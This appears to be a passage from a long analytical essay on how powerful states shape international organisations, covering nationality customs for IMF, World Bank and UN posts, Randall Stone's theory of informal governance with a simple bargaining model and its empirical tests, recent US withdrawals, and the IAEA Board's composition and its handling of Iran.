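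The managing director formally makes that appointment, according to the Buenos Aires Times. Dan Katz moved into the job in October 2025 from his post as chief of staff to the US Treasury secretary. His duties include overseeing the IMF's reviews of many of the most important economies and its large lending programmes (IMF, 2025).

### How two blocs keep two jobs

The arrangement dates from 1946. Many people had expected Harry Dexter White, the American official who had designed much of the IMF, to be its first managing director. The US government decided that it was more important for an American to head the World Bank, because the Bank would have to sell bonds on Wall Street, and that it would be improper for Americans to head both. The IMF job went to Camille Gutt, a Belgian.

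The IMF's board can choose a managing director by a simple majority of the votes cast, though it prefers consensus. European Union members have about a quarter of the votes. Britain, Switzerland and Norway bring Europe's share to nearly a third, and the United States brings the total to about 48 percent. With Japan's 6 percent, they have a majority. All the other members together have about 46 percent, so they cannot elect anyone whom Europe, the United States and Japan all oppose. The shares on the board differ slightly because it groups members into constituencies.

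Either bloc could withdraw support from the other's candidate, but it would then risk losing its own post at the next vacancy. That vacancy would come soon, because recent selections have come in pairs, with less than a year between the two.

| Selection | Winner | Rivals | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMF, June 2011 | Christine Lagarde, France | Agustín Carstens, Mexico | Consensus |
| World Bank, April 2012 | Jim Yong Kim, United States | Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, Nigeria; José Antonio Ocampo, Colombia, who withdrew | Divided board |
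| World Bank, April 2019 | David Malpass, United States | None | Unanimous |
| IMF, September 2019 | Kristalina Georgieva, Bulgaria | None | Consensus |
| World Bank, May 2023 | Ajay Banga, United States | None | Russia reportedly abstained |
| IMF, April 2024 | Georgieva, second term | None | Consensus |

The best chance to break the custom came in 2011. Greece, Ireland and Portugal were borrowing from the IMF, and critics asked why the borrowers' neighbours should choose the IMF's head. The directors for Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa jointly called for an end to the convention, but their governments did not agree on a candidate. Canada, Australia and much of Latin America backed Carstens, who ran Mexico's central bank. China, Russia and Brazil eventually backed Lagarde, and the United States announced its support for her on the day of the decision. Two weeks later Lagarde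 proposed a Chinese official, Zhu Min, for a new, fourth deputy managing director post, which Chinese nationals have held ever since. It is not publicly known whether China had asked for the post in return for its support.

The next year African governments backed Okonjo-Iweala, Nigeria's finance minister, for the World Bank. Russia, Mexico and South Korea joined Europe, Japan and Canada in supporting Kim. Neither contest is a clear conflict case, because the countries outside the two blocs split. Since then no rival has reached a vote. Lebanon nominated a banker, Ziad Hayek, in 2019 but withdrew his name. Hayek said it did so under pressure from other governments.

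The custom has overridden at least one written rule. The IMF's by-laws barred anyone aged 65 or over from becoming managing director, which excluded Stanley Fischer, a former first deputy, in 2011, when he was 67. In 2019 the European governments held a vote among themselves and settled on Georgieva, who was about to turn 66. The IMF's members then abolished the age limit.

The custom determines the leader's nationality, but the other bloc can still object to the person. In 2000 the European Union nominated Caio Koch-Weser, a German deputy finance minister, to head the IMF. The Clinton administration publicly called him too weak a candidate. He won 43 percent of the votes in a trial ballot, with many directors abstaining, and withdrew. Germany then proposed Horst Köhler, who got the job. The United States, the dominant member, had blocked the joint choice of a large group of partners but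 could not take the post away from them. Similarly, in 2007 European governments helped force out the World Bank's president, Paul Wolfowitz, over a pay rise he had arranged for his companion, and President George W. Bush chose another American, Robert Zoellick, to replace him.

### The permanent members' posts at the United Nations

The five permanent members of the UN Security Council (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France) can each veto the choice of secretary-general, who appoints the heads of UN departments and of several agencies. In 1992 the General Assembly resolved that, as a general rule, no one should succeed someone from the same country in a senior post. But the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Exploring Member State Dominance Over UN Senior Appointments* counted at least 30 senior posts that two or more nationals of the same state had held since 2007.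 Its table, which runs to 2024, lists 21 of the 30 under the permanent members, including 12 for the United States and five for Britain.

Some of these posts are among the most important in the organisation. A French national has run peacekeeping since 1997. Since 2007, Americans have headed political affairs, Britons humanitarian affairs, and Chinese nationals economic and social affairs. The NYU Center on International Cooperation attributes the pattern since 2007 to Ban Ki-moon, who allotted these departments to particular states when he became secretary-general. His successor, António Guterres, kept the allocation. The Global Observatory's *Why Race and Gender Matter in National Monopolies at the UN* (2024) notes that Russia has had the counter-terrorism office.

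The pattern is rather different across all senior posts. Researchers recorded the nationality of the people in roughly 80 top positions in the UN Secretariat, the UN's permanent staff, each year from 1947 to 2007. Americans held over 30 percent of these posts in the earliest years, but their share fell steadily until about 1980. Citizens of other rich democracies mostly replaced them. In 2007 Western Europe, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand still held 47 percent of the posts, with 12 percent of the world's population. Chinese citizens held about 1 percent of the posts on average over the whole period.

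A country's contribution to the UN budget predicted its share of senior posts far better than its population did. The most reliable predictor was the size of its diplomatic network. When a country's share of the world's embassies rose by one percentage point, its share of senior posts rose by 0.6 to 0.7 points. Lobbying seems to help, though a country that opens embassies also trains more people who could fill these posts. The United States lost a large part of its overall share but kept or gained the posts it cared about most. The number of a state's nationals in senior posts is therefore a poor measure of this kind of control.

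Two of the American posts are at agencies that depend on voluntary donations. All eight heads of UNICEF, the children's fund, have been Americans. The latest, Catherine Russell, came directly from the White House, according to UN News' *Senior White House official Catherine Russell appointed new UNICEF chief* (2021). European governments tried to take the post in 1995 with a Finnish candidate, Elisabeth Rehn. The secretary-general, Boutros Boutros-Ghali, wanted a woman, so he rejected President Clinton's first choice, but he then accepted another American, Carol Bellamy.

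The custom is more recent at the World Food Programme (WFP). A Dutchman, a Salvadoran, a Canadian and an Australian led it before 1992, and only Americans have led it since. PassBlue's *Trump Nominates an ‘America First’ Advocate* (2026) describes an unwritten understanding that the United States selects the head because it is the largest donor. When Cindy McCain said in February 2026 that she would step down, the State Department confirmed one day later that it would nominate an American (Psaledakis, *US intends to nominate an American to UN World Food Programme*, 2026).

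The formal procedure for choosing the head of the World Food Programme (WFP) looked open. Reuters' *UN accepts Trump nominee to head World Food Programme* (2026) reports that 54 people applied and nine made the shortlist. In September the job went to President Trump's nominee, Luke Lindberg, a senior official in the US Department of Agriculture. The WFP's income had dropped from $10 billion in 2024 to $6.4 billion in 2025, partly because of American cuts, but the United States was still the largest donor.

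### Does the leader's nationality change decisions?

Nobody can directly measure the effect of a leader's nationality at the World Bank, because it has never had a permanent president who wasn't American. The Asian Development Bank, whose presidents have all been Japanese, presents the same problem, as does the IMF. The evidence comes from bodies where the leader's nationality changes.

The clearest estimate is for the European Union. Its agriculture commissioner manages what was long the largest part of the budget, and must by law serve the Union rather than a home government. Two economists compared each country's share of EU spending when it supplied this commissioner with its share at other times. Holding the post raised a country's share of the whole budget by about one percentage point, or €850 million a year. The share had not been rising before the appointment, so the result is unlikely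 to reflect countries that were already gaining money when they got the post. This is a large effect, but an agriculture commissioner has money to spend in every member state, including their own, whereas the president of the World Bank has no fund to spend in the United States.

Another study tracked each country's staff in 25 UN agencies from 1996 to 2022, allowing for changes that affected all countries in a given year. When one of a country's nationals was head or deputy head of an agency, the country's professional staff there grew about 4 percent a year faster than otherwise. The study found no such effect on support staff, whom agencies mostly hire locally, and no sign of faster growth before the leader arrived. The gain could reach 20 percent over five years, but some of the estimates shrink after the first year.

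Part of this gain may come from money, since countries with a national in charge of an agency also gave it more in voluntary contributions, and donors can often place their own people in the programmes they pay for. More staff does not necessarily mean more control, and the study did not test whether the extra staff changed any agency's policy.

One objection to this line of research is that leaders become loyal to the institution they run. Richard Colino had been Comsat's negotiator, but he opposed the American government as head of Intelsat. Loyalty probably depends on who controls the official's next job. Soviet nationals at the UN were on loan from their government, and a US Senate committee claimed in 1985 that they reported to Soviet diplomats and that about a quarter were intelligence officers. The committee was hardly neutral, but the NYU Center on International Cooperation makes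 a milder version of this point about officials of any country who expect to return home.

Governments may also choose people for views they already hold, in which case nationality explains little. Before David Malpass became president of the World Bank, he negotiated the 2018 capital increase, with its higher charges for China, as a US Treasury official. Shareholders had adopted that policy under his predecessor. Similarly, Lindberg had promoted exports of American crops as food aid, while the WFP had been moving toward cash and local purchases. Another American might disagree with him. The United States also doesn't strictly need the post to get its way on food aid, since it already requires some of its donations to consist of American food.

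The commissioner study cannot separate loyalty to a country from the views or contacts a person brings to the job. This distinction may not matter much to the partners, because a state that can choose the person can choose someone who agrees with it and will keep agreeing without instructions. The right to nominate is therefore more valuable than the nominee's nationality. Its influence is also harder to detect, because the nominee and the government never need to discuss a decision.

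### Breaking a custom and breaking a rule

The Asian Development Bank lends to poorer countries in Asia and the Pacific. Its charter requires the president to come from a member country in the region, and by custom that country is Japan. A majority of the governors, representing a majority of the votes, elects the president. Masato Kanda, first elected in 2024, is the eleventh Japanese president in a row, according to Asia Business Daily's *New ADB President 'Again' Japanese... 11 Consecutive Since Establishment*. He was the only candidate both then and in 2026, when all 69 members voted to give him a second term, according to Jiji Press' *ADB President Kanda Given 2nd Term*.

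Members of the Asian Development Bank (ADB) could elect a South Korean or Indian president simply by voting for one, and Japan, with about 13 percent of the votes, could not stop them. Electing an American would require amending the charter, which takes two thirds of the governors with three quarters of the votes. Japan and the United States together hold just over a quarter, so they could block the change. The custom of choosing a Japanese president is a much weaker legal barrier than the charter, yet no one stands against the Japanese candidate. Curtis Chin, a former US ambassador to the bank, has called for it to stop choosing its leaders by nationality, but according to Devex's *On the ADB presidency, stop using nationality as a factor*, he also found the tradition understandable given Japan's contributions.

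The charters of the IMF and the World Bank do not mention the nationality of their heads. If they reserved the posts by nationality, the United States could veto any change to that rule. Because they don't, Europe and a few large developing countries could elect a Mexican or an Indian to run the IMF over American objections. The European members are best placed to end the custom, but they have the least reason to because they would lose the IMF post. The next vacancies should come in 2028 at the Bank and 2029 at the Fund.

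At the UN, the secretary-general alone could break most of these customs, because the secretary-general makes the appointments. (For the WFP, the head of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization must agree.) This rarely happens, and a common explanation is that secretaries-general want the permanent members' votes for a second term. But Guterres had no further term to win when he accepted Lindberg, less than four months before leaving office, so the agency's need for American money explains that appointment better.

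The history of the UN Development Programme supports this. Americans ran it from its founding in 1966 until 1999. In the mid-1990s Congress cut the American contribution, and European governments together came to pay far more than the United States. They claimed the post, and in 1999 Kofi Annan gave it to a Briton, Mark Malloch Brown, and no American has held it since.

The department posts depend less on donations and more on the veto. Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, and the Security Council has not agreed on a successor. In the Council's tenth trial ballot, on 30 November, Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica led with 11 of the 15 members in favour, but two of the four against her were permanent members, according to ABC News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026). The next secretary-general will need all five permanent members to withhold their vetoes, and will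 then decide whether those countries' nationals keep the departments.

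## Exceptions for the strongest member: the theory of informal governance and its tests

Unlike the custom of reserving a post, which applies at every vacancy, some unwritten practices apply only in urgent cases, when the strongest member cares greatly about a decision and the others let it set aside normal procedure. Randall Stone calls such practices informal governance, and he developed his theory mainly by studying the IMF. The American veto there does not cover loans to individual countries, but American officials have shaped several of the largest loans.

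### Why the other members accept exceptions

*The Scope of IMF Conditionality* (Stone 2008) offers an explanation of who controls the IMF without assuming that it is simply an American tool or that its staff run it for their own benefit. Weaker states would have little reason to join in the first case, and governments would have little reason to give the staff so much authority in the second.

It depends on a distinction between three kinds of power, which Stone (2013), in *Informal governance in international organizations*, defines. Formal power consists of votes, vetoes and committee seats. Structural power comes from having an attractive outside option whose use would hurt the other members. Informal power is the ability to get results inside the body by going around its normal channels, for example by lobbying its head. The argument then has five steps:

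1. A state that can do well outside the body cannot credibly promise to obey a rule that would badly damage its interests.
2. The other members want it to stay, because the body is worth more to them with its money and support.
3. They therefore let it take temporary control when it cares intensely about a decision.
4. In return, it accepts formal rules that give them more say over ordinary decisions than their strength alone would earn.
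5. The exchange lasts only while membership, exceptions included, is better for the weaker states than leaving.

Members rarely write any of this down or even discuss it.

### The bargain in symbols

A simplified version of the argument shows what limits each side. For the leading state, let v be the value of a decision that the body makes as the leader wishes, s what the leader loses if the body follows its normal rules instead, c the cost of overriding those rules (mostly bad publicity and lost trust), and w what the leader could get by acting alone. It has three choices:

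- obey the rules, worth v − s
- override them, worth v − c
- act alone, worth w

Suppose v is 10, w is 4 and c is 5. In a routine case where s is 3, obeying is worth 7, so the leader obeys. In an urgent case where s is 8, obeying is worth 2, acting alone 4 and overriding 5, so the leader overrides. If the partners raised c to 7 to prevent this, overriding would be worth only 3 and the leader would act alone. Partners can discourage overrides only while c stays below v − w, and a better outside option for the leader lowers that limit.

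For a partner, let b be its gain from an ordinary decision, d its loss from an overridden one, u what it could get outside the body, and p the share of decisions that the leader overrides. The partner stays as long as

(1 − p)b − pd ≥ u, which means p ≤ (b − u) / (b + d)

If b is 10, d is 20 and u is 1, the partner will tolerate overrides in up to 30 percent of decisions. If it finds a better alternative and u rises to 4, the limit drops to 20 percent.

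How easily the strongest member can override the rules depends partly on how members design the body. Stone expects overrides to be easy where officials have wide discretion and work in private, as at the IMF. He expects them to be harder where judges must give legal reasons, as in trade disputes at the World Trade Organization, because openly pressing a judge looks improper. Bodies where governments debate openly fall in between. He also expects more informal influence where power is more unequal and the strongest member's interests change more suddenly.

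### Influence before the board meets

Before an IMF loan reaches the executive board, staff write a confidential brief that sets out the limits for the negotiation. They then visit the country, negotiate with its government and report back. The managing director takes the agreement to the board, which cannot amend it and almost always approves it unanimously. A member that wants different terms therefore has to influence the staff and the managing director before the board votes.

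Most members cannot do this. Apart from the borrower's own representative, directors do not join the missions or see the briefs, and directors told Stone that they never asked to. The secrecy is sensible, since a director who knew the staff's bottom line might reveal it to the borrower. But the American director routinely interviewed the heads of missions to Latin America before and after their trips, and senior US Treasury officials were involved in the details of the loans to Mexico, Russia, Indonesia and South Korea. During the Korean talks of 1997, David Lipton, a Treasury official who later became the IMF's first deputy managing director, stayed at the same Seoul hotel as the IMF's negotiators.

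Comsat wrote Intelsat's proposals. At the IMF an international staff writes them, but the United States can learn what is in them and object while they are still drafts. The United States also has a large diplomatic service, and the IMF's headquarters are in Washington. France and Britain have used similar influence on behalf of some former colonies in Africa. When Japan tried to intervene over Indonesia and South Korea, the United States firmly rebuffed it.

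### What the loan records show

Stone's 2008 study tested the theory on the conditions attached to IMF loans, such as limits on public borrowing or a promise to privatise a company. If the United States intervenes as a favour to a friendly government, its influence should reduce the number of conditions. This should happen only for countries that matter to the United States, and only when they badly need the money, because a borrowing government will not use up its influence in Washington on a minor loan.

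The data came from IMF records of 96 borrowing countries between 1992 and 2002. Stone sorted the conditions into 19 categories and counted how many applied at each review; the average was six. He used American foreign aid as the main sign that a country mattered to the United States.

Stone first estimated separately how much each country wanted a loan and how willing the IMF was to lend. The records show only the loans on which both agreed, so Stone separated the two by assuming that some factors affected only one side. For instance, he assumed that American aid could affect the IMF's willingness to lend but not the country's wish to borrow. He then used these estimates, along with data on each country's economy and politics, to explain the number of categories at 2,794 points in the life of the loans.

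Recipients of American aid were 39 percent more likely to get the IMF's approval, though this estimate was barely statistically significant. Aid from other rich countries had no visible effect.

The effect of American aid on conditions depended on how vulnerable the borrower was, meaning how heavy its debt payments were, how much short-term debt it had and how much it depended on trade. Among highly vulnerable borrowers with capable administrations, a one-standard-deviation increase in American aid was associated with a third fewer categories of conditions. Countries with weak administrations gained less. American aid did not reduce conditions for borrowers that were not vulnerable, and vulnerability made no difference in countries that received no American aid.

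This pattern is better evidence than a simple link between aid and easy terms, because any hidden difference between countries would also have to explain why aid recipients get easier terms only in a crisis. But the study measured the range of conditions, not their strictness, and left out those that a country must meet before the board approves the loan. It also inferred American intervention from aid and did not observe it directly.

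The prediction that American influence reduces conditions has since needed correction, because that influence can make terms harsher or easier depending on what the United States wants. Park and Stone, in *Lobbying for Conditionality*, cite evidence that in 1997 the United States insisted on intrusive financial conditions for Indonesia and South Korea over the objections of other directors. They also found that IMF loans tended to carry more financial conditions when financial firms lobbied in Washington specifically about banking, and fewer when the same firms lobbied on many subjects at once, as they do when a large borrower is close to collapse.

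### Loans to temporary members of the Security Council

Ten of the fifteen seats on the UN Security Council are temporary, and countries hold them for two years. Researchers can use these terms as a test, because a seat makes a country's vote more valuable for a short time without changing its economy. Ilyana Kuziemko and Eric Werker found in 2006 that temporary members received more American aid, especially when the Council faced important votes.

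In two 2009 papers, Axel Dreher, Jan-Egbert Sturm and James Vreeland looked for the same pattern at the IMF and the World Bank. In data on 191 countries from 1951 to 2004, temporary members were more likely to take part in IMF programmes, and there was some evidence that they faced fewer conditions. In data on 157 countries from 1970 to 2004, temporary members received more World Bank projects, but not larger loans.

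Later results are less clear. Copelovitch and Powers (2021), in *Do We Really Know What We Think We Know About the Politics*, included Council seats in their analysis of IMF lending since 1974. A seat had no effect on a country's chance of a new programme or on the size of the loan, but in six of eight tests it was associated with about nine fewer conditions, on a scale that gives some conditions more weight. They recorded whether a country had held a seat in the previous year, so they would have missed any reward a country received in its first year on the Council.

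Even the stronger results do not show that one state controls lending. Several large shareholders may want the same country's vote, and then none of them would have to override the others.

### Mexico in 1995

Testing the theory also requires cases in which members disagreed, because statistics cannot show what each member wanted before a particular decision. One such case began in December 1994, when Mexico devalued its currency and investors pulled out so quickly that the government was soon close to default. President Clinton asked Congress to back a $40 billion rescue, but Congress balked. The United States then pressed the IMF for a larger loan, while European governments wanted a smaller IMF loan and more American money.

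At the end of January 1995 the managing director, Michel Camdessus, raised the IMF's planned contribution from $7.8 billion to $17.8 billion. The total was nearly seven times Mexico's quota, and the normal ceiling was three times. The board approved it on 1 February, although several European directors, including those for Germany and Britain, abstained and complained that they had almost no time to consider it. The US Treasury offered up to $20 billion more from a fund it could use without a vote in Congress.

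The United States got the larger loan it wanted for Mexico mainly because Camdessus had committed himself to the figure before the board met. Directors could have rejected the loan, but they would have risked a collapse there.

Scholars disagree about why the Europeans gave way. In Stone's theory, the loan was an override they tolerated to keep the United States committed to the IMF. Copelovitch and Powers point out that the United States was not threatening to act alone. It had just shown that it could not lend enough by itself, so the IMF had a larger gap to fill. On this view, a good outside option can weaken the leader, because its partners will tell it to use its own money first.

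The United States did not always prevail in IMF decisions about Mexico. In 1989 it strongly supported a 40 percent increase in an IMF loan, which Mexico wanted in order to help pay its commercial banks, but Britain and Germany opposed the increase and got it postponed. The danger was less immediate then, so a delay was probably less frightening.

### Large shareholders or the staff?

The main rival explanation is that the formal rules still matter and several large shareholders decide together. Copelovitch and Powers argue that researchers have mistaken this for American control because the five largest shareholders at the time (the United States, Japan, Germany, France and Britain) usually favoured the same borrowers. Between 1983 and 2003, measures of how closely each of the five voted with borrowers at the UN correlated with one another at 0.75 to 0.94.

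They also doubt that voting with the United States at the UN makes a country important to it, since most of these votes are not binding. They therefore compared UN votes with two other measures of closeness, which treaties and which international organisations a country had joined. The table shows what happened when a country was one standard deviation further from the United States.

| Measure of distance | Chance of a new IMF programme | Size of loan | Weighted conditions |
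|---|---|---|---|
| UN votes | 3.4 points lower | No clear effect | About 10 more |
| Treaties | 5.7 points higher | About 60 percent larger | About 10 more |
| All international organisations studied | No clear effect | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Organisations with powers to intervene or enforce | No clear effect | No clear effect | About 26 more |

These results considerably weaken the claim that the United States can direct IMF money to its friends. They do less to weaken Stone's 2008 finding, which relied on aid rather than UN votes, since UN votes had no significant effect in that study. On conditions, three of the four measures support Stone's view that closeness to the United States helps. But closeness to the five large shareholders as a group often predicted the outcome about as well, so the results do not show whose influence it was.

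To separate the two explanations, researchers need cases where the large shareholders disagree. Copelovitch and Powers tested whether closeness to the United States still helped a borrower when the other four were further from or closer to that borrower than the United States was. In most versions of the test, this gap made no difference. The Greek debt crisis provides some evidence on the other side. According to Park and Stone, the Obama administration at first let Germany lead because a Greek default mainly threatened European banks. In 2015 the IMF refused to lend to Greece again unless European governments agreed to reduce its debt. They would not, and they financed the third rescue without the IMF. Park and Stone think the IMF could turn down most of its leading members only with firm American support.

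They also distinguish loans from general policies. Members disagree more about general policies, because these will affect them repeatedly, so the board debates them properly and the outcome follows the votes. The United States can block a change to general policy but cannot impose one, whereas it can do both on loans to single countries. If so, formal votes and informal influence explain different decisions at the same institution.

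A third group of explanations puts the staff in charge. In one version, the staff want to extend their own power, so they would presumably impose the most conditions on the most desperate borrowers. Stone's 2008 study found instead that countries eager for a loan got fewer conditions than reluctant ones. In another version, the staff favor officials who share their beliefs. Stephen Nelson found in 2014 that governments got easier treatment when their economic officials had training similar to that of the IMF's staff. This is compatible with Stone's theory, in which the staff decide ordinary cases. It would become an alternative if shared training also explained the easy terms that American allies receive in a crisis, but Stone's data can't test this because they don't include the officials' training.

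### Withdrawals in 2025 and 2026

An outside option is hard to study because it works best when the leader never has to use it. The United States has recently used it openly. In January 2025 President Trump ordered withdrawal from the World Health Organization (WHO), and about two weeks later he ordered a review of American support for all international organisations. On 7 January 2026 he directed the government to leave 66 of them, including 31 UN entities, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations* (2026). IBFD's *United States Orders Withdrawal from 66 International Entities* explains that, for the UN entities, this means the United States stops taking part or stops paying. The IMF and the World Bank, where American influence is unusually strong, were not on the list.

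Leaving gives a state leverage only if the other members would make concessions to keep it. Secretary of State Marco Rubio described the 66 bodies as redundant, mismanaged, ineffective or opposed to American interests, according to the American Society of International Law (ASIL). If the United States did not want what these bodies produced, it did not leave them to bargain for better terms.

The WHO is a better test, because the United States was its largest donor. In May 2025, while the United States was leaving, the other members adopted an agreement on pandemics and raised their own regular contributions by 20 percent. They lost American money and the United States lost its say over the agreement, which fits Stone's view that open use of the outside option is a failure of the bargain. But the case also suggests that partners will sometimes accept losing the leader when its terms are too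 demanding or too uncertain.

Such departures are less unusual than they look. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2026) counted 488 withdrawals from international organisations since 1914 and found no rising trend. States often left after failing to reform an organisation from within, and many later came back. The United States left UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, in 1984 and 2018 and returned both times, then announced a third departure in 2025. *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?*, an earlier study by von Borzyskowski and Vabulas covering withdrawals from 1815 to 2014, found that one member's exit may do an organisation little harm, but that several exits make its collapse more likely. When the leading power of a region left, the organisation sometimes reformed or became more resilient.

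*Exit Threats in Regional International Organizations* (Panke, Grundsfeld and Tverskoi, 2025) studied more than 120 threats to leave and linked them partly to a lack of influence and to defeats in majority votes. A dominant member that quietly gets its exceptions has less need to threaten to leave, so the number of threats it makes is a poor measure of its power.

Weaker states can also stop relying on an organization without leaving it. After the crises of the 1990s, many countries built large currency reserves so they would not need the IMF again. By 2008 the IMF had so few borrowers that it planned to cut its payroll by 15 percent. Stone blames the loss of borrowers on American overuse of exceptions, though a strong world economy had also reduced the need for loans. The global financial crisis then brought borrowers back, and in 2009 members agreed to triple the IMF's resources.

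### Why higher stakes weaken shared rules

In the notation above, the leader obeys only while s is smaller than c. Overrides should therefore become more likely as its stakes in a decision rise, so years of obedience in routine business are poor evidence of how it will behave when it considers a decision vital. The evidence from the IMF fits this prediction, since American influence showed up in crises and among important borrowers, but no study has directly measured how much the United States cared about each loan.

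High stakes also make partners less willing to tolerate overrides. They accept an occasional override because many ordinary decisions make up for it. If a partner would lose 970 instead of 20 from one overridden decision, with b still at 10 and u at 1, the share of overrides it can tolerate falls from 30 percent to less than 1 percent. No realistic number of routine decisions could make up for that loss, which is a problem for any consortium whose product might shift the balance of power, as AGI could.

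Partners who foresee such a loss may refuse to give the body much authority. Stone explains the World Trade Organization's limited powers this way, arguing that its members expect their conflicts over trade to last. The European Union's members have likewise kept most foreign policy for themselves. Verdier's *The Dilemma of Informal Governance* reaches a compatible result with a different model, in which outside options can sustain informal cooperation, but only when the temptation to break it is mild.

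## The IAEA: technical inspectors under a political board

Like the IMF, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has an expert staff under a political board. At the IMF, the United States can influence a loan while the staff are still drafting it. IAEA inspectors check whether countries are diverting nuclear material to weapons, and government delegates decide what to do about the findings. The IAEA mostly inspects facilities that belong to others, so it is not a consortium. But it has dealt with a technology of great military importance since 1957, and some writers propose it as a model for an AI inspectorate.

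### From a declaration to the Security Council

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, recognises five nuclear powers. All its other members promise not to build nuclear weapons and must sign a safeguards agreement that lets IAEA inspectors verify the promise. A case can then go through five steps.

| Step | What happens | How states can influence it |
|---|---|---|
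| Declaration | The country lists its nuclear material and describes its facilities | It can leave things out |
| Inspection | Inspectors measure material, check seals and cameras, and take samples | The country can refuse access or reject individual inspectors, and other states can supply intelligence |
| Report | The director general informs the Board of Governors | Governments lobby over wording and timing |
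| Finding | The Board decides whether the country is in non-compliance | Members can vote, abstain or press for delay |
| Referral | The Board reports the country to the UN Security Council | Any permanent member can veto sanctions |

The director general and the Board have discretion in the last three steps, although Article XII of the IAEA's Statute makes them sound automatic. Under Article XII, inspectors "shall report any non-compliance" to the director general, who passes the report to the Board, which "shall report" it to the Security Council. In practice, the director general can write about "failures" or "breaches" and leave the Board to decide whether they amount to non-compliance. The Board has also treated the finding and the referral as separate decisions. Iran's first referral came four months after the finding, and its second fifteen months after.

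The few states with large intelligence services help decide where IAEA inspectors look, because the agency can buy satellite images but has no spies. Inspectors can test the information they receive. The agency's 2011 report on suspected weapons research in Iran drew on information from more than ten member states, and Iran complained that it could not see many of the original documents.

### How the 35 seats are filled

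The Board has 35 members with one vote each. A simple majority of those voting, excluding abstentions, decides most questions, but the budget requires a two-thirds majority.

The outgoing Board designates the ten members "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy". If any of eight world regions has no member among the ten, the Board also designates the most advanced member from that region. This has produced 13 designated seats, with renewable one-year terms. The General Conference, where every member state has one vote, elects the other 22 members to two-year terms, and they cannot serve two elected terms in a row.

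The same 13 states sat on the Boards of 2009–10, 2020–21 and 2023–24, according to lists from the IAEA and Luxembourg Forum's *Board of Governors Elects New Chair and Other Officers*. They are the five nuclear powers recognised by the treaty (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France), plus Argentina, Australia, Brazil, Canada, Germany, India, Japan and South Africa. Argentina and Brazil can both stay on the Board because one can hold an elected seat while the other holds a designated one.

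No agreed test defines "most advanced". According to *A Long and Tiresome Journey*, Mayhew's (2026) history of the Board's composition, an expert group set up in 1995 largely agreed on criteria but not on how to weight them. The sitting members therefore have wide discretion to redesignate one another. In 1956 India warned that domination by a few industrial countries would create a new "colonial situation", and from 2015 Iran complained of a "self-perpetuating, quasi-permanent membership". A state can also lose its seat for political reasons. In 1977 the Board gave South Africa's designated seat to Egypt, although South Africa had the more advanced nuclear industry, and the apartheid government never regained the seat.

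Other states cannot stand for election because they belong to none of the regional groups. Israel is one, since Arab states have opposed its entry to the Middle East and South Asia group. Mayhew counted 12 such states in 2026. Kazakhstan tried for three decades to join a group and entered the Far East group only after threatening to contest a seat at the 2025 conference.

In 1999 the members approved an amendment to enlarge the Board to 43, but two thirds of them must formally accept it before it takes effect. By 2025 only 68 had accepted it, and the number required had risen from 96 in 2007 to 120 because new countries kept joining. Developing countries have mostly pushed for enlargement, while the United States, Britain and other developed countries have resisted or delayed it. By contrast, a 1984 amendment that made room for China among the designated members passed quickly.

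These rules favour the advanced nuclear states as a group but give the United States little power of its own. On Coleman's measures, each of the 35 members has a power of about 0.14 to prevent or to initiate a decision if all of them vote. Under the IMF's simple majority rule, the United States is decisive about three times in four. Its influence on the IAEA board depends on allies. If the United States, Britain, France and Germany always vote together, as they have in recent years on Iran, their joint power rises to about 0.53.

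### Who pays

The IAEA's regular budget is more than €400 million a year. Members pay according to a scale based on the UN's, with a discount for poorer countries on the cost of safeguards. The United States pays the largest share, about a quarter, and also gives the most in voluntary contributions, which fund help to developing countries and many special projects. Donors can earmark voluntary contributions for work they favour, such as the extra monitoring in Iran under the 2015 nuclear agreement.

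Larger contributions do not directly bring more votes, though a member loses its vote if its arrears reach two years' contributions. The largest contributor can still threaten to leave. In September 1982 the General Conference rejected the credentials of Israel's delegation, after Israel had bombed an Iraqi reactor the year before. The United States, which had opposed the rejection, walked out and suspended its payments to limit the effect of the vote. It returned in 1983, after the director general confirmed that Israel was still a full member.

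Something similar may have happened in September 2025. Iran, Russia and China proposed a resolution against attacks on nuclear sites but withdrew it under American pressure, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *IAEA wraps annual conference with key nuclear resolutions*. Diplomats said the United States had raised the possibility of cutting its funding. There was no vote, so it is unclear whether most members supported the resolution. Such pressure does not always work. A year later, members elected Iran to a committee that helps run the conference, despite American efforts to prevent it, according to the Iranian mission's account in Press TV's *Iran wins IAEA General Committee seat* (2026). Press TV is Iranian state media, and the seat carries little power.

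### Iran, South Korea and Egypt

Between 2002 and 2005 the IAEA learned that three countries had done nuclear work without declaring it. The Board reported only Iran to the Security Council.

| | Iran | South Korea | Egypt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undeclared work | Enriched uranium with centrifuges and lasers, and separated a little plutonium | Enriched about 0.2 grams of uranium with lasers, and separated under a gram of plutonium | Irradiated small amounts of uranium and thorium, and left imported material undeclared |
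| How it came to light | An exile group revealed secret sites in August 2002 | The government disclosed it in August 2004 | Inspectors noticed published papers by Egyptian scientists |
| The Board's response | Finding of non-compliance in 2005, referral in 2006 | A statement of "serious concern" in November 2004 | No resolution |

The facts explain much of the difference. Iran had hidden its work for 18 years, bought centrifuge designs on the black market and repeatedly changed its story. It was also building a plant at Natanz for about 50,000 centrifuges. Building it in secret was not itself a breach, because Iran's agreement at the time required notice only 180 days before nuclear material arrived. South Korea and Egypt had done small experiments, and both cooperated once the inspectors knew about them.

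But South Korea had enriched some of its uranium to 77 percent, far closer to weapons grade than anything Iran was then known to have made. It had also refused earlier requests to visit sites linked to its laser work. If small amounts and later cooperation were enough to avoid a finding, Romania and Libya should have avoided one too. In 1992 a new Romanian government disclosed that its communist predecessor had separated about a tenth of a gram of plutonium. The Board reported this to the Security Council for information only. In March 2004 the Board did the same with Libya, which had just given up a weapons programme, and praised its cooperation.

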